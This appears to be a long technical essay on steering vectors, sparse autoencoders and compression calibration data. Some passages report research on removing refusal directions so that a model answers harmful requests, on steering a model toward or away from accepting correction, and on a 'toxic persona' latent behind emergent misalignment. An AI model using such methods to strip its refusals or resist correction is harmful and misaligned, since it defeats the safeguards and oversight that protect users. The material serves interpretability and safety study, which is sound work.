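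Each pair repeats one multiple-choice question with two different answers. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. To build a vector for accepting correction, the positive example ends with the letter for "yes" and the negative example with the letter for "no". The software runs both through the model, records the activations of one layer at the answer letter, and calculates

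v = average activations on positive examples − average activations on negative examples

When the model later writes an answer, the software adds v to that layer's activations at every token after the prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. The operator scales v by a chosen strength, and a negative strength pushes the model away from the behaviour.

In a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, adding the vector for accepting correction raised the average probability of the answer matching that behavior from 57% to 83%, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 45%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the vector also raised GPT-4's rating of free-form answers from 2.8 to 4.7 on a ten-point scale. Free-form answers don't involve choosing a letter, so the vector must have contained more than a preference for "A" or "B". The refusal vector did not change the rating of free-form answers, which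 stayed at 4.6.

Panickssery and colleagues argue that changing only the answer cancels out other variables. This holds for the question's wording, which is identical in both examples. But the answer letter differs in every pair, so its effect cancels only if each letter is the positive answer equally often.

### How the answer letter gets in

Suppose the behaviour contributes 2 units to the difference between the two examples in each pair. The answer letter contributes 3 units at right angles to that, counted as +3 when the positive answer is "A" and −3 when it is "B". If the positive answer is "A" in 80% of pairs, the letter's average contribution is

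0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8

The vector is therefore (2, 1.8) instead of (2, 0). Researchers compare directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The cosine between this vector and the intended direction is 2/√(2² + 1.8²), or about 0.74.

| Pairs in which "A" is the positive answer | Letter's average contribution | Cosine with the intended direction |
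|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 0.74 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 0.55 |

Collecting more pairs in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the letter's average would stay at 1.8. Balancing the letters removes the error completely.

Other differences are harder to balance. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that positive and negative prompts often differ in length, syntax, wording, answer format and framing. One formality pair in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a professional email about quarterly performance with a text message to a friend about the quarter. The audience and medium change with the formality, so a vector built from such pairs might make a model write more like an email. A more careful set would also include casual emails and formal text messages.

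Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, asked a small Llama model whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model always answered "entailment", so it got all 4,957 contradictions wrong. They then built a vector from the difference between questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. But the questions it got right were all entailments and the ones it got wrong were all contradictions, so the correct label separated the two groups just as well as success did.

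Accuracy rose to 100% when the vector was applied only to contradictions, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the model's reasoning. The vector was then applied to 500 entailment questions of a kind the model normally answered with 99.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 40.4% because the model labelled 298 of them as contradictions. The vector had its full effect when added only at the final label, and no effect when added only during the written reasoning. On three other reasoning tests, it gave the same accuracy as adding a constant to the label's score.

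These checks are good evidence that the vector changed the label and not the reasoning. The evidence that the damage was unavoidable is weaker. Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength fixed the contradictions without spoiling the entailments, but one of their tables lists 100% accuracy on the full test at three lower strengths.

### Balanced pairs can still steer unevenly

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised the answer letters in advance so that each was the positive answer about half the time. They built vectors for 40 datasets and tested them on two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. In several datasets, the vector lowered the model's score for the positive answer relative to the other answer on almost half the inputs, though not always by enough to change the model's answer.

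The letters still made a difference. Steering worked better on one dataset about accepting correction when the matching answer was "B", and on one about self-awareness when it was "A". An imbalance in the pairs can't explain this. The model apparently responds differently to the same vector depending on how the options are presented, so balancing the pairs can correct the vector's direction while steering still works better for one letter than the other. Tan and colleagues didn't find out why.

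They also found that datasets that worked well on one model tended to work well on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They conclude from this that steerability depends mostly on the dataset and less on the model. But the datasets covered different behaviours, so the correlation can't show whether the weak datasets had poor examples or covered behaviours that are hard to steer with any examples.

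Telling these explanations apart requires different examples of the same behaviour. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais et al., 2026) compared seven refusal datasets and found that a score for the vector's effect ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 on one model and 0.67 to 0.96 on another.

### Different vectors with similar averages

The format of the examples seems to matter less than their source. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares vectors built from the same questions in seven prompt formats. Some formats attached the answer, some added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and some included five worked examples. The test covered 36 multiple-choice datasets but only one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat.

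Vectors made from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on the pair of formats. Every format still moved the average score in the right direction, and none was clearly best. But about a third of test questions moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

The letter example shows how vectors that are nearly at right angles can have the same average effect. Suppose that "A" is the positive answer in 80% of one set of pairs and "B" is the positive answer in 80% of another. The resulting vectors are (2, 1.8) and (2, −1.8), with the same behaviour component, opposite letter components and a cosine of 0.10. If a unit in either direction affects the answer equally, the first vector gives a push of 3.8 when the matching answer is "A" and 0.2 when it is "B", and the second does the reverse. Both average 2 on a balanced test, although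 they work on different questions.

Other accidental differences between formats could have the same result. The follow-up thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports a similar pattern. For many pairs of formats, the effects had a correlation above 0.8 across datasets, but the correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative. Averages can therefore hide changes in individual answers after steering, as they do after compression.

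The lowest cosines also have a simpler cause, which is where the activations are recorded. In formats with the answer attached, they come from the answer itself, but in the others they come from just before the model answers, when it is doing a different computation. Among formats with the answer attached, the cosines ranged from 0.25 to 0.86.

### Predicting which vectors will be reliable

Braun looked for properties of the example pairs that predict whether a steering vector will work. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. Another is separability, or how little the positive and negative examples overlap along the line between their averages. Across the 36 datasets, higher values of both were associated with larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

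The thesis attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that a single direction can't represent well, rather than to too few examples. Braun used 250 pairs, and for most datasets 150 pairs were enough to produce a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one from 500 pairs.

Low agreement doesn't prove this, however, because accidental differences that cancel in the average can lower the agreement without harming the vector. With balanced letters in the earlier example, each pair's difference is either (2, 3) or (2, −3). These average to (2, 0), which is exactly the right vector, but each has a cosine of only 0.55 with it.

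High agreement doesn't guarantee good steering either. When Braun added instructions to the examples, the pairs agreed much more closely, and in formats without an attached answer, ten pairs were enough for a stable vector in most datasets. But these formats steered no better overall. The pairs probably agreed partly because they all contained similar instructions. Directional agreement is useful for comparing datasets written in the same format, but rewriting the examples to increase it may not improve steering.

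### Several directions for refusal

Models refuse for many reasons, so refusal shows more clearly what the examples control. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built 11 vectors from different kinds of requests. Some requests were harmful, some lacked necessary information, and others asked for something the model couldn't do or treated it as a person. Most of the vectors shared the same pool of harmless comparison prompts, so the differences between those vectors came from the refusal prompts.

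In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these vectors were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of them made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The vectors differed more in how they made the model refuse, such as by citing a policy, asking for missing details or gently deflecting the question. Joad and colleagues attribute the increase in refusals to a core of SAE latents that the vectors share.

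The similarity is partly a result of strong steering. At the reported strengths, most of the vectors made Gemma refuse at least 99% of the requests it should refuse and at least 90% of the harmless ones, which left little room for differences. On Llama-3-8B, one vector produced refusal rates of only 65% and 70%. Joad and colleagues also tested weaker settings and found broadly the same trade-off, although vectors from requests unrelated to safety took effect more gradually.

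Some of the differences in direction may also reflect the topics of the prompts. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for this with 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in the same format. In each set, one prompt asked for something the model couldn't know, another asked for something unsafe, and each had a close match that the model should answer. The cosine similarity between the two refusal directions was 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, and 0.71 for the Gemma model that Joad and colleagues used. Better matching may explain why these values are higher than Joad's typical ones, but so may the choice of layer, because Son and colleagues reported the one where the two directions agreed most.

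The two kinds of refusal were still not interchangeable. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from the activations was right 80–86% of the time on refusals for lack of knowledge, but one trained on refusals for lack of knowledge was right only 58–63% of the time on safety refusals. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), it is still unclear how many directions refusal requires.

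The pairs therefore only partly define the behaviour. For a given model and layer, they determine the vector, but several different vectors can make the model refuse about equally often. The choice of pairs affects the wording of the refusal more than the refusal rate and, in the multiple-choice tests, has more effect on which answers change. A developer who compared refusal vectors only by their refusal rates could choose one that makes the model cite a safety policy to someone who merely left out a detail. Using such a vector to restore refusals lost in compression could also make the model refuse more harmless requests.

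## Which concepts can a sparse autoencoder find in a model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) mostly finds concepts that are common in its training text. It can miss a rare concept that the model uses well, so a missing latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Researchers often use SAEs to explain behaviour, as Joad and colleagues did for refusal, but these explanations can use only the latents that training produced. Those latents depend on which text the SAE was trained on, how much text there was, and chance.

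### Why frequency matters

An SAE rebuilds a layer's activations, one token at a time, from its dictionary of directions. Each latent has one direction, and the latent's own activation sets how much of that direction goes into the sum. Training looks for the dictionary that minimises, on average over all tokens,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here x is the model's activations, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of them, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the latents' activations, which are never negative. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many latents at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This form assumes that every direction has length 1. TopK, another common design, keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents for each token.

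Because the objective is an average over tokens, the value of a latent depends on how often it is useful:

| Concept | Error saved when it appears | How often it appears | Average saving per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common concept | 5 | 1 token in 1,000 | 0.005 |
| Rare concept | 20 | 1 token in 100,000 | 0.0002 |
| The same rare concept, in text that features it | 20 | 1 token in 500 | 0.04 |

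A small dictionary would include the common concept and omit the rare one, even though including the rare one would reduce error four times as much on each token where it appears. The rare concept would reduce total error more than the common one if it appeared on more than 1 token in 4,000. The sparsity penalty doesn't change this reasoning much, because a latent adds to the penalty only on tokens where it is active.

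Rare text has little influence on either compression or the training of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Unlike compression, an SAE doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can still use a concept that the SAE omits, but researchers can't use that SAE to find it.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found that the dictionary size needed to capture a concept depended systematically on the concept's frequency. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but even the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them, as O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) note in *Resurrecting the Salmon*.

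A shortage of latents can't fully explain the gaps, because training can apparently fail to find a concept even when the dictionary has room for it. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Some of them may represent extremely rare concepts, but Templeton and colleagues treat them as "dead" and expect better training to reduce their number.

### Web text or chat logs

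Harmful requests are rare on ordinary web pages but fairly common in conversations with chatbots. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used this difference in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* to test how much the training text matters. They trained two SAEs on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one using the Pile and the other using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens.

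They then computed the model's refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests and tried to rebuild it from each SAE's latents. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than the chat SAE did with one.

Such a large gap would be hard to predict from the usual quality scores. One of these, explained variance, is the share of the variation in a model's activations that an SAE reproduces. On chat logs, it was 81.2% for the chat SAE and 75.4% for the Pile SAE. On the Pile, the order reversed, with 74.2% for the chat SAE and 80.8% for the Pile SAE.

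The two most important chat latents for the refusal direction were active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. One of the top Pile latents responded to line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Kissane and colleagues suggest that the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions, so the Pile SAE had a latent only for the broader concept, as expected from the frequency argument.

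In a test on 100 harmful requests, removing the chat latent's direction from the model's activations overcame refusals more often than removing the Pile latent's direction, and slightly more often than removing the refusal direction.

Kissane and colleagues trained two more SAEs on the base (pre-trained) version of Qwen to separate the effect of the text from that of the model. The base-model SAE trained on chat logs reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, so the text mattered more than the model version for this concept.

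The researchers tested one small model and one SAE design, and they trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text, so chance could have affected the size of the gap. The chat logs' advantage may also come partly from their format. The researchers wrapped each Pile passage in the chat format as if a user had sent it, but chat messages are usually shorter than Pile documents, so the chat SAE probably saw many more ends of requests, which is where the researchers measured the refusal direction. An SAE trained on 100 million tokens of the users' requests alone also beat the Pile SAE, so the replies weren't essential to the advantage.

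### Adding a missing subject

Other researchers have trained SAEs on text about a single subject. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, mostly from entrance and licensing exams. These SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity than Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs trained on general text.

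The medical SAE's latents also looked more useful to a doctor. They included latents for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, while the Gemma Scope examples included latents for the word "often" and for "a" and "an". But these are selected examples, and the Gemma Scope ones came from an SAE with 32,000 latents, apparently half as many as the medical SAE had.

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires, but explained variance can't establish that. A rare disease is still rare in medical text, so an SAE could lack a feature for it and still reconstruct the average token well. The researchers also gave all the questions the same layout, which should make the activations easier to reconstruct.

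Training a new SAE from scratch for each subject takes a lot of compute, and the new SAE may be poor at everything else. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) kept an existing SAE unchanged and trained a small second one on its errors. If the first SAE rebuilds x as x̂, the second learns to predict x − x̂ on text about the new subject, and adding the two outputs gives the final reconstruction. The second SAE had 1,024 latents and used about five per token.

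These are the shares of variance explained before and after the addition, in per cent:

| Text | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 45.5 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 71.3 |
| Chemistry | 57.1 | 71.6 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| United Nations debates | 69.3 | 77.4 | 66.8 | 75.6 |

The score on general text changed by less than 1% in every case. By contrast, retraining the whole Qwen SAE on the debates raised its score on them to 85.0% but lowered its score on general text from 71.9% to 51.5%. An SAE can therefore lose old concepts as it gains new ones, unless something protects the existing latents.

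Fitting the errors separately contributed little to this result. When Koriagin and colleagues added 1,024 new latents to the original dictionary and trained only those on the debates, the score was also 77.4%, and the general score was 71.6%. The new text and the frozen old latents seem to account for most of the benefit. The experiment measured only reconstruction, so it doesn't show which concepts of chemistry or diplomacy the new latents captured.

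### When pretraining text is enough

An SAE trained on ordinary text can still reveal a lot about a chat model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied a surprising side effect of training OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice about a single subject. For example, after learning to give incorrect advice about car maintenance, the model suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

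Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They applied it to the chat model before and after it was fine-tuned on bad advice, and looked for latents whose activation had risen. One of these, the "toxic persona" latent, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The change in this latent's activation also separated all the misaligned models in the comparison from the aligned ones.

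This is consistent with the frequency argument. Villains and toxic speech are common in novels and on the web, so pretraining text gives an SAE many examples to learn from, but it contains few refusals by an AI assistant. The dictionary was also 64 times as large as the ones Kissane and colleagues used. Text for training an SAE therefore needs to contain the concept, but it doesn't always have to look like chat.

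Wang and colleagues point out that their case was fairly easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, could produce it readily, and were comparing a model with itself after brief extra training. They also didn't report a matching SAE trained on chat logs, which might have found other relevant latents.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how well SAEs carry over from base models to chat models. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on six base models, using 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama. Here too, changing the text mattered more than changing the model. Switching the test text from SlimPajama to chat logs increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. Both increases were very small for the Qwen2.5 models, perhaps because their base versions had already been trained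 on many conversations.

In Gemma-2-2B, the SAE again reconstructed activations well but captured refusal poorly. The best combination of eight latents had a cosine similarity of only 0.30 with the refusal direction. The best combination of 64 reached 0.51, which means that those latents together account for about a quarter of the direction's squared length. Kissane and colleagues had wondered whether a wider SAE would solve the problem. The Gemma SAE was twice as wide and was trained on five times as much text, but the model and SAE design also differed, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

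Although the reconstruction was only partial, removing the direction built from the 64 latents cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, the same effect as removing the true refusal direction. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. An SAE's latents can therefore be combined to approximate a concept even when a person could not recognise that concept in any single latent or short list of latents.

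Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly puts existing concepts to new uses instead of creating new ones. Their results are stronger evidence that fine-tuning reuses concepts than that it rarely creates new ones. An SAE trained only on a base model cannot represent a concept that first appears in the chat model, and the missing three-quarters of the refusal direction could include something new. SAEs trained on the chat models with chat logs also reconstructed chat activations better, despite having a quarter as much training text.

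### The effect of chance

Two training runs produce different dictionaries even with the same model and text. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had a counterpart in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 latents each. In smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, the figure was 42%.

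Some latents that appeared in only one SAE were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might have missed the first pattern. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs of Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. Rarely active latents were the least likely to be shared, so a concept's frequency affects both whether an SAE can find it and how reliably it does.

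*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reports more reassuring results. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and found that the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Latents that almost never reappeared were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and often responded to spelling or punctuation. Removing the unstable latents hardly affected the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones.

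The unstable latents also tended to lie within the same region of the activation space from run to run, although their individual directions differed. Suppose one SAE has three latents at right angles to one another, and a second SAE has a latent exactly midway between them. That latent has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of the three, so it doesn't count as a match, but the three together can reproduce it perfectly. In such cases, both SAEs have captured the same information but divided it differently. This difference matters less for reconstruction than for a researcher who wants to name the concept that a single latent represents.

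Comparisons between training texts therefore need several seeds. The result from Kissane and colleagues is more credible than one from a single pair of SAEs, because chat logs outperformed the Pile both within the chat model and across the two versions of the model. But one SAE per text doesn't show how much the figure of 32 latents would vary between seeds.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that some of the instability comes from training text that is unfamiliar to the model. They had each model generate the training text for its own SAEs, given only the marker that opens a document. In Pythia 2.8B, SAEs trained on this text shared 29.1% of their latents between two seeds, compared with 12.8% to 22.3% for three collections of instructions and answers. In Pythia 1.4B, the share was no higher with self-generated text than with two of the three collections.

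Web text was usually at least as good as self-generated text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the shared proportion was 9.1% for self-generated text, 9.4% for FineWeb (a collection of web pages) and 10.7% for the Pile. Cho and colleagues think web text is varied enough to cover what these models learned. But self-generated text produced fewer "fake" latents in five of seven models. They define these as latents that are active on more than 10% of random token sequences.

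None of these measures shows whether self-generated text covers more concepts. Two SAEs could agree closely even if both omit a concept that was rare in their training text.

### How much text

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data instead of the subject. They trained SAEs on random samples of 5, 25 and 50 million activations, one per token of web text, and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the 500-million level even with the smallest sample. The individual latents took much longer to settle:

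| Activations used | Latents matching the 500-million version, BatchTopK | Latents matching the 500-million version, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

These figures are for Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK, and ReLU is the design with the sparsity penalty described above. Two SAEs trained on all 500 million activations from different seeds would disagree on some latents, so the highest achievable match rate may be well below 100%. But the match rate was still rising at 50 million activations, long after reconstruction had levelled off. The medical SAEs used about 50 million tokens, so a second run might produce a noticeably different list of medical latents even if their high explained variance is reliable.

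The method of selecting activations from the same text also mattered. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with selecting activations that were as different from one another as possible. Random selection gave better reconstruction because it kept common activations well represented. Selecting for variety favoured unusually large activations, and in 79% of comparisons it produced latents that were easier to describe, as measured by an automatic test. A researcher who wants faithful overall reconstruction might therefore choose different data from one who wants interpretable latents.

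### What a missing latent means

A search can fail to find a latent even when the SAE contains it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma Scope for latents that indicate whether a model can answer a question. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, the dataset of passage-based questions described earlier. In a late layer, the best latents were correct on about 80% of SQuAD examples, compared with about 90% for a probe trained on the model's full activations.

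In an earlier layer, the latents from this search did much worse on other material, such as equations with missing values and questions about the ages of celebrities. The same SAE had other latents that worked well on that material, but the researchers had not found them using the SQuAD examples. Reference data therefore affects the result both when researchers train the SAE and when they search it.

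If a search for a concept such as deception finds no latent, the model may lack the concept, or the concept may have been too rare in the training text, or this run may have missed it. The SAE may also have spread it over dozens of latents, as with refusal in Gemma, or the search examples may have been too narrow. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by testing the model's behaviour, as with the London boroughs, or by computing a direction from contrasting examples. If adding or removing that direction changes the behaviour as expected, the model represents something relevant that the SAE doesn't isolate.

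Finding a latent also calls for caution, because it may not reflect anything the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on language models with random weights and still obtained latents with plausible explanations. Those models had learned nothing, so the patterns must have come from the text run through them.

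## Can the choice of reference data be neutral?

The choice of reference data can't be neutral when a model's uses compete for a fixed number of bits or weights. The mix of text in the calibration sample determines how much an error on each use counts, and the right mix can't be worked out from the model alone. The choice can still be impartial, in the sense that nobody made it to favour a particular group or benchmark, and it hardly matters when compression does little damage.

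### Shares as exchange rates

Suppose a sample contains text for several uses, such as coding, medical questions and chat in Swahili. The average layer-wise error per token is then

error = p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ + p₃E₃ + …

where p₁ is the first use's share of the sample and E₁ is the average error on its tokens. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Brain Surgeon*, derive the same result for languages, by showing that C for a mixed sample is the sum of one matrix per language.

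The shares determine how much error on one use is accepted to reduce error on another. If a sample is 80% coding and 20% Swahili, minimising the total error means accepting up to four extra units of error per token on Swahili to avoid one on coding. This trade-off arises only if the two uses compete. Changing the shares would make no difference if both uses relied on the same weights, or if the budget were large enough to keep everything.

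Under heavy pruning, calibration data that helps preserve one use of a model can sacrifice another. Xu and colleagues removed 60% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's weights with SparseGPT. When they calibrated with C4, the model kept 60.7% of its original score on general language and 14.5% on maths. With MetaMath, a set of maths problems, it kept 46.2% on general language and 52.2% on maths. None of the 15 single sources they tried preserved every skill.

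Experiments like this can measure how much each use loses with each calibration sample, but not how many points of maths are worth one point of general language. Ranking the model's weights by importance doesn't settle the question either, because such rankings themselves depend on the calibration text, as *GPrune-LLM* (2026) points out. Anyone who sets the shares of each kind of text therefore acts as if some uses matter more than others. The resulting priorities may differ from the ones they intended, since text that produces larger activations has more influence per token.

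### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar problem. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. The claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient requires more certainty than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

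Some philosophers replied that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave the decision to others. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this is the probability, which requires the same kind of judgement. He claimed only that scientists' method requires them to weigh values, not that they do so consciously. He wrote that making these judgements "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly" leaves part of the method out of control. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in this argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

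Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Inductive risk, a term she takes from Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Her examples come from studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Within a given experiment, a stricter test of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. False alarms lead to needless costs for industry, and missed effects harm public health. Reducing both kinds of error takes a better experiment, and a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. In compression, the equivalent of a better experiment is a larger budget, such as eight bits instead of four.

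Douglas observes that researchers usually take their significance level from the tradition of their field or from a statistics package. Engineers often choose C4 in the same way, by copying the GPTQ paper or a software example. Douglas also argues that scientists can't leave the weighing of errors to those who apply the science, because scientists make many of these choices before anyone else sees the results. A person who downloads a compressed model is in a similar position to those who apply the science, because the publisher has already decided which errors to tolerate.

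The analogy with inductive risk isn't exact. Inductive risk comes from uncertainty, but a developer who knew exactly what every sample would do would still have to choose between maths and general language. The argument about competing uses would therefore hold even if Rudner were wrong about science. Douglas separates the consequences of error from the direct consequences of an action, and the calibration choice involves both. Inductive risk enters most clearly when the developer accepts, after a limited set of tests, that the compressed model is good enough to release.

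### Three objections

The choice of reference data is purely technical only if someone has already specified what the model is for and how serious each kind of error is. Suppose 98% of the questions put to a hospital's assistant are about appointments and 2% are about drug doses. A sample that matches the logs gives doses a weight of 2%. If a mistake about a dose is 100 times as serious as one about an appointment, doses should make up about two-thirds of the sample. Finding the text that best meets that target is an empirical problem, and often a hard one, but someone has to supply the factor of 100 first. People who publish compressed models for anyone to download usually have no such target.

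The choice of reference text often has too small an effect to matter. When Xu and colleagues removed 30% of the weights, an even mix of four kinds of text beat C4 by only 4.6 points on average, compared with 18.8 points at 60%. The pruning method can also matter more than the text. *Less Is More?* (2025) examined the fairness of pruned models' summaries of political tweets and reviews, and found that the choice of method changed all four fairness measures more than the calibration set did. For multilingual models under moderate expert pruning, *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* recommends English text as a practical first choice, provided that developers check the result in the target language. Douglas makes a similar allowance for research in which errors are very unlikely or affect nothing outside the field. If compression does negligible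 damage, a sample still implies a ranking, but the ranking has little effect, which is another reason to measure the damage first, as the finance study recommended.

However, whether an effect looks small depends on the tests. At 60% pruning, Xu and colleagues compared four samples on two commonsense tests, and the averages differed by 2.85 points. On code, C4 preserved 0.4% of the original score, while the even mix preserved 52.3%. An average across all the skills can also hide losses. Under Wanda, four single sources gave overall scores within 0.92 points of each other, but their scores for general language, code and maths differed by between 5.7 and 7.2 points. Choosing the tests involves much the same judgement as choosing the text.

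A broad default can still favour some uses over others, although some people defend it as neutral. C4's web pages cover a great many topics, yet with SparseGPT they preserved almost no coding ability. Breadth across uses does help. The even mix took a quarter of its 128 passages from each of four pools (general text, commonsense, code and maths), and after 60% pruning the model kept 58.8% of its performance, compared with 40.0% for C4. On benchmarks not used to build the samples, the figures were 64.4% and 44.4%.

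Even a carefully balanced mix depends on someone's choice of categories. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this one left out other languages and safety. Equal shares also depend on how the categories are divided. Counting Python and Java separately would raise code's share from 25% to 40%. The overall score gives the same four categories equal weight, which suits a sample that does so too. Judged on code alone, a mix with extra code did better, preserving 59.8%. A broad default can prevent a developer from tuning the sample to a favourite benchmark, but it still assigns a weight to each use.

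### What each selection rule assumes

Each common way of choosing reference data makes sense if one accepts a particular goal:

| Rule | Goal it assumes | What it tends to neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Match the expected use | Every request counts equally | Rare requests with serious consequences |
| Match the pretraining mix | Errors matter in proportion to the training text | Languages and subjects with little text |
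| Let the model write the data | The text a model tends to produce is the text worth protecting | Abilities it seldom shows without a prompt |
| Balance groups, or protect the worst-off | Groups count equally, or the largest loss should be as small as possible | Groups that nobody listed, and sometimes the majority |
| Use no data | An error counts equally whichever input it affects | Uses that depend on a few very active inputs |

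Zeng and colleagues argue for matching the calibration data to the pretraining mix. They compressed BLOOM, a multilingual model, using 256 passages in 20 languages, in roughly the same proportions as its training data. English got 87 passages and simplified Chinese 47, while ten languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Igbo, got one each. Perplexity rose less than when they used only English passages, even on English text. Giving each language an equal share also generally worked better than using only English, but they say it is not the best setting.

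Their derivation shows that a proportional sample approximates the error over the training text, but not that developers should minimise that error. A training mix largely reflects how much text was available and what the original developers chose to include, not how many people speak each language. Zeng and colleagues also found that compression degrades performance more in languages with a smaller share of the training data, so proportional sampling gives the least weight to the languages that compression damages most easily.

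Plain rounding uses no reference data and treats all inputs alike, but it still affects users differently. In the four-bit Llama test by Chimoto and colleagues, it raised perplexity by 14% in English and 42% in Hausa. Going without data also does much more damage in heavy pruning. Magnitude pruning, which uses no reference data, left LLaMA-3.1-8B with less than a tenth of its original performance.

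Some rules select text by its own properties. Monaco and colleagues choose passages for their varied vocabulary, without running the model. Their method works about as well as one based on the model's perplexity and is about 240 times as fast, but it assumes that passages with a varied vocabulary also cover a variety of uses.

### Average use or the worst-off group

The difference between these goals is easiest to see with two groups of users. Suppose that group A makes 90% of requests and group B makes 10%, and that three calibration samples produce three versions of a model. The table gives the points each group loses:

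| Version | Loss for A | Loss for B | Average over requests | Average over groups | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 20 | 3.8 | 11 | 20 |
| Second | 4 | 10 | 4.6 | 7 | 10 |
| Third | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

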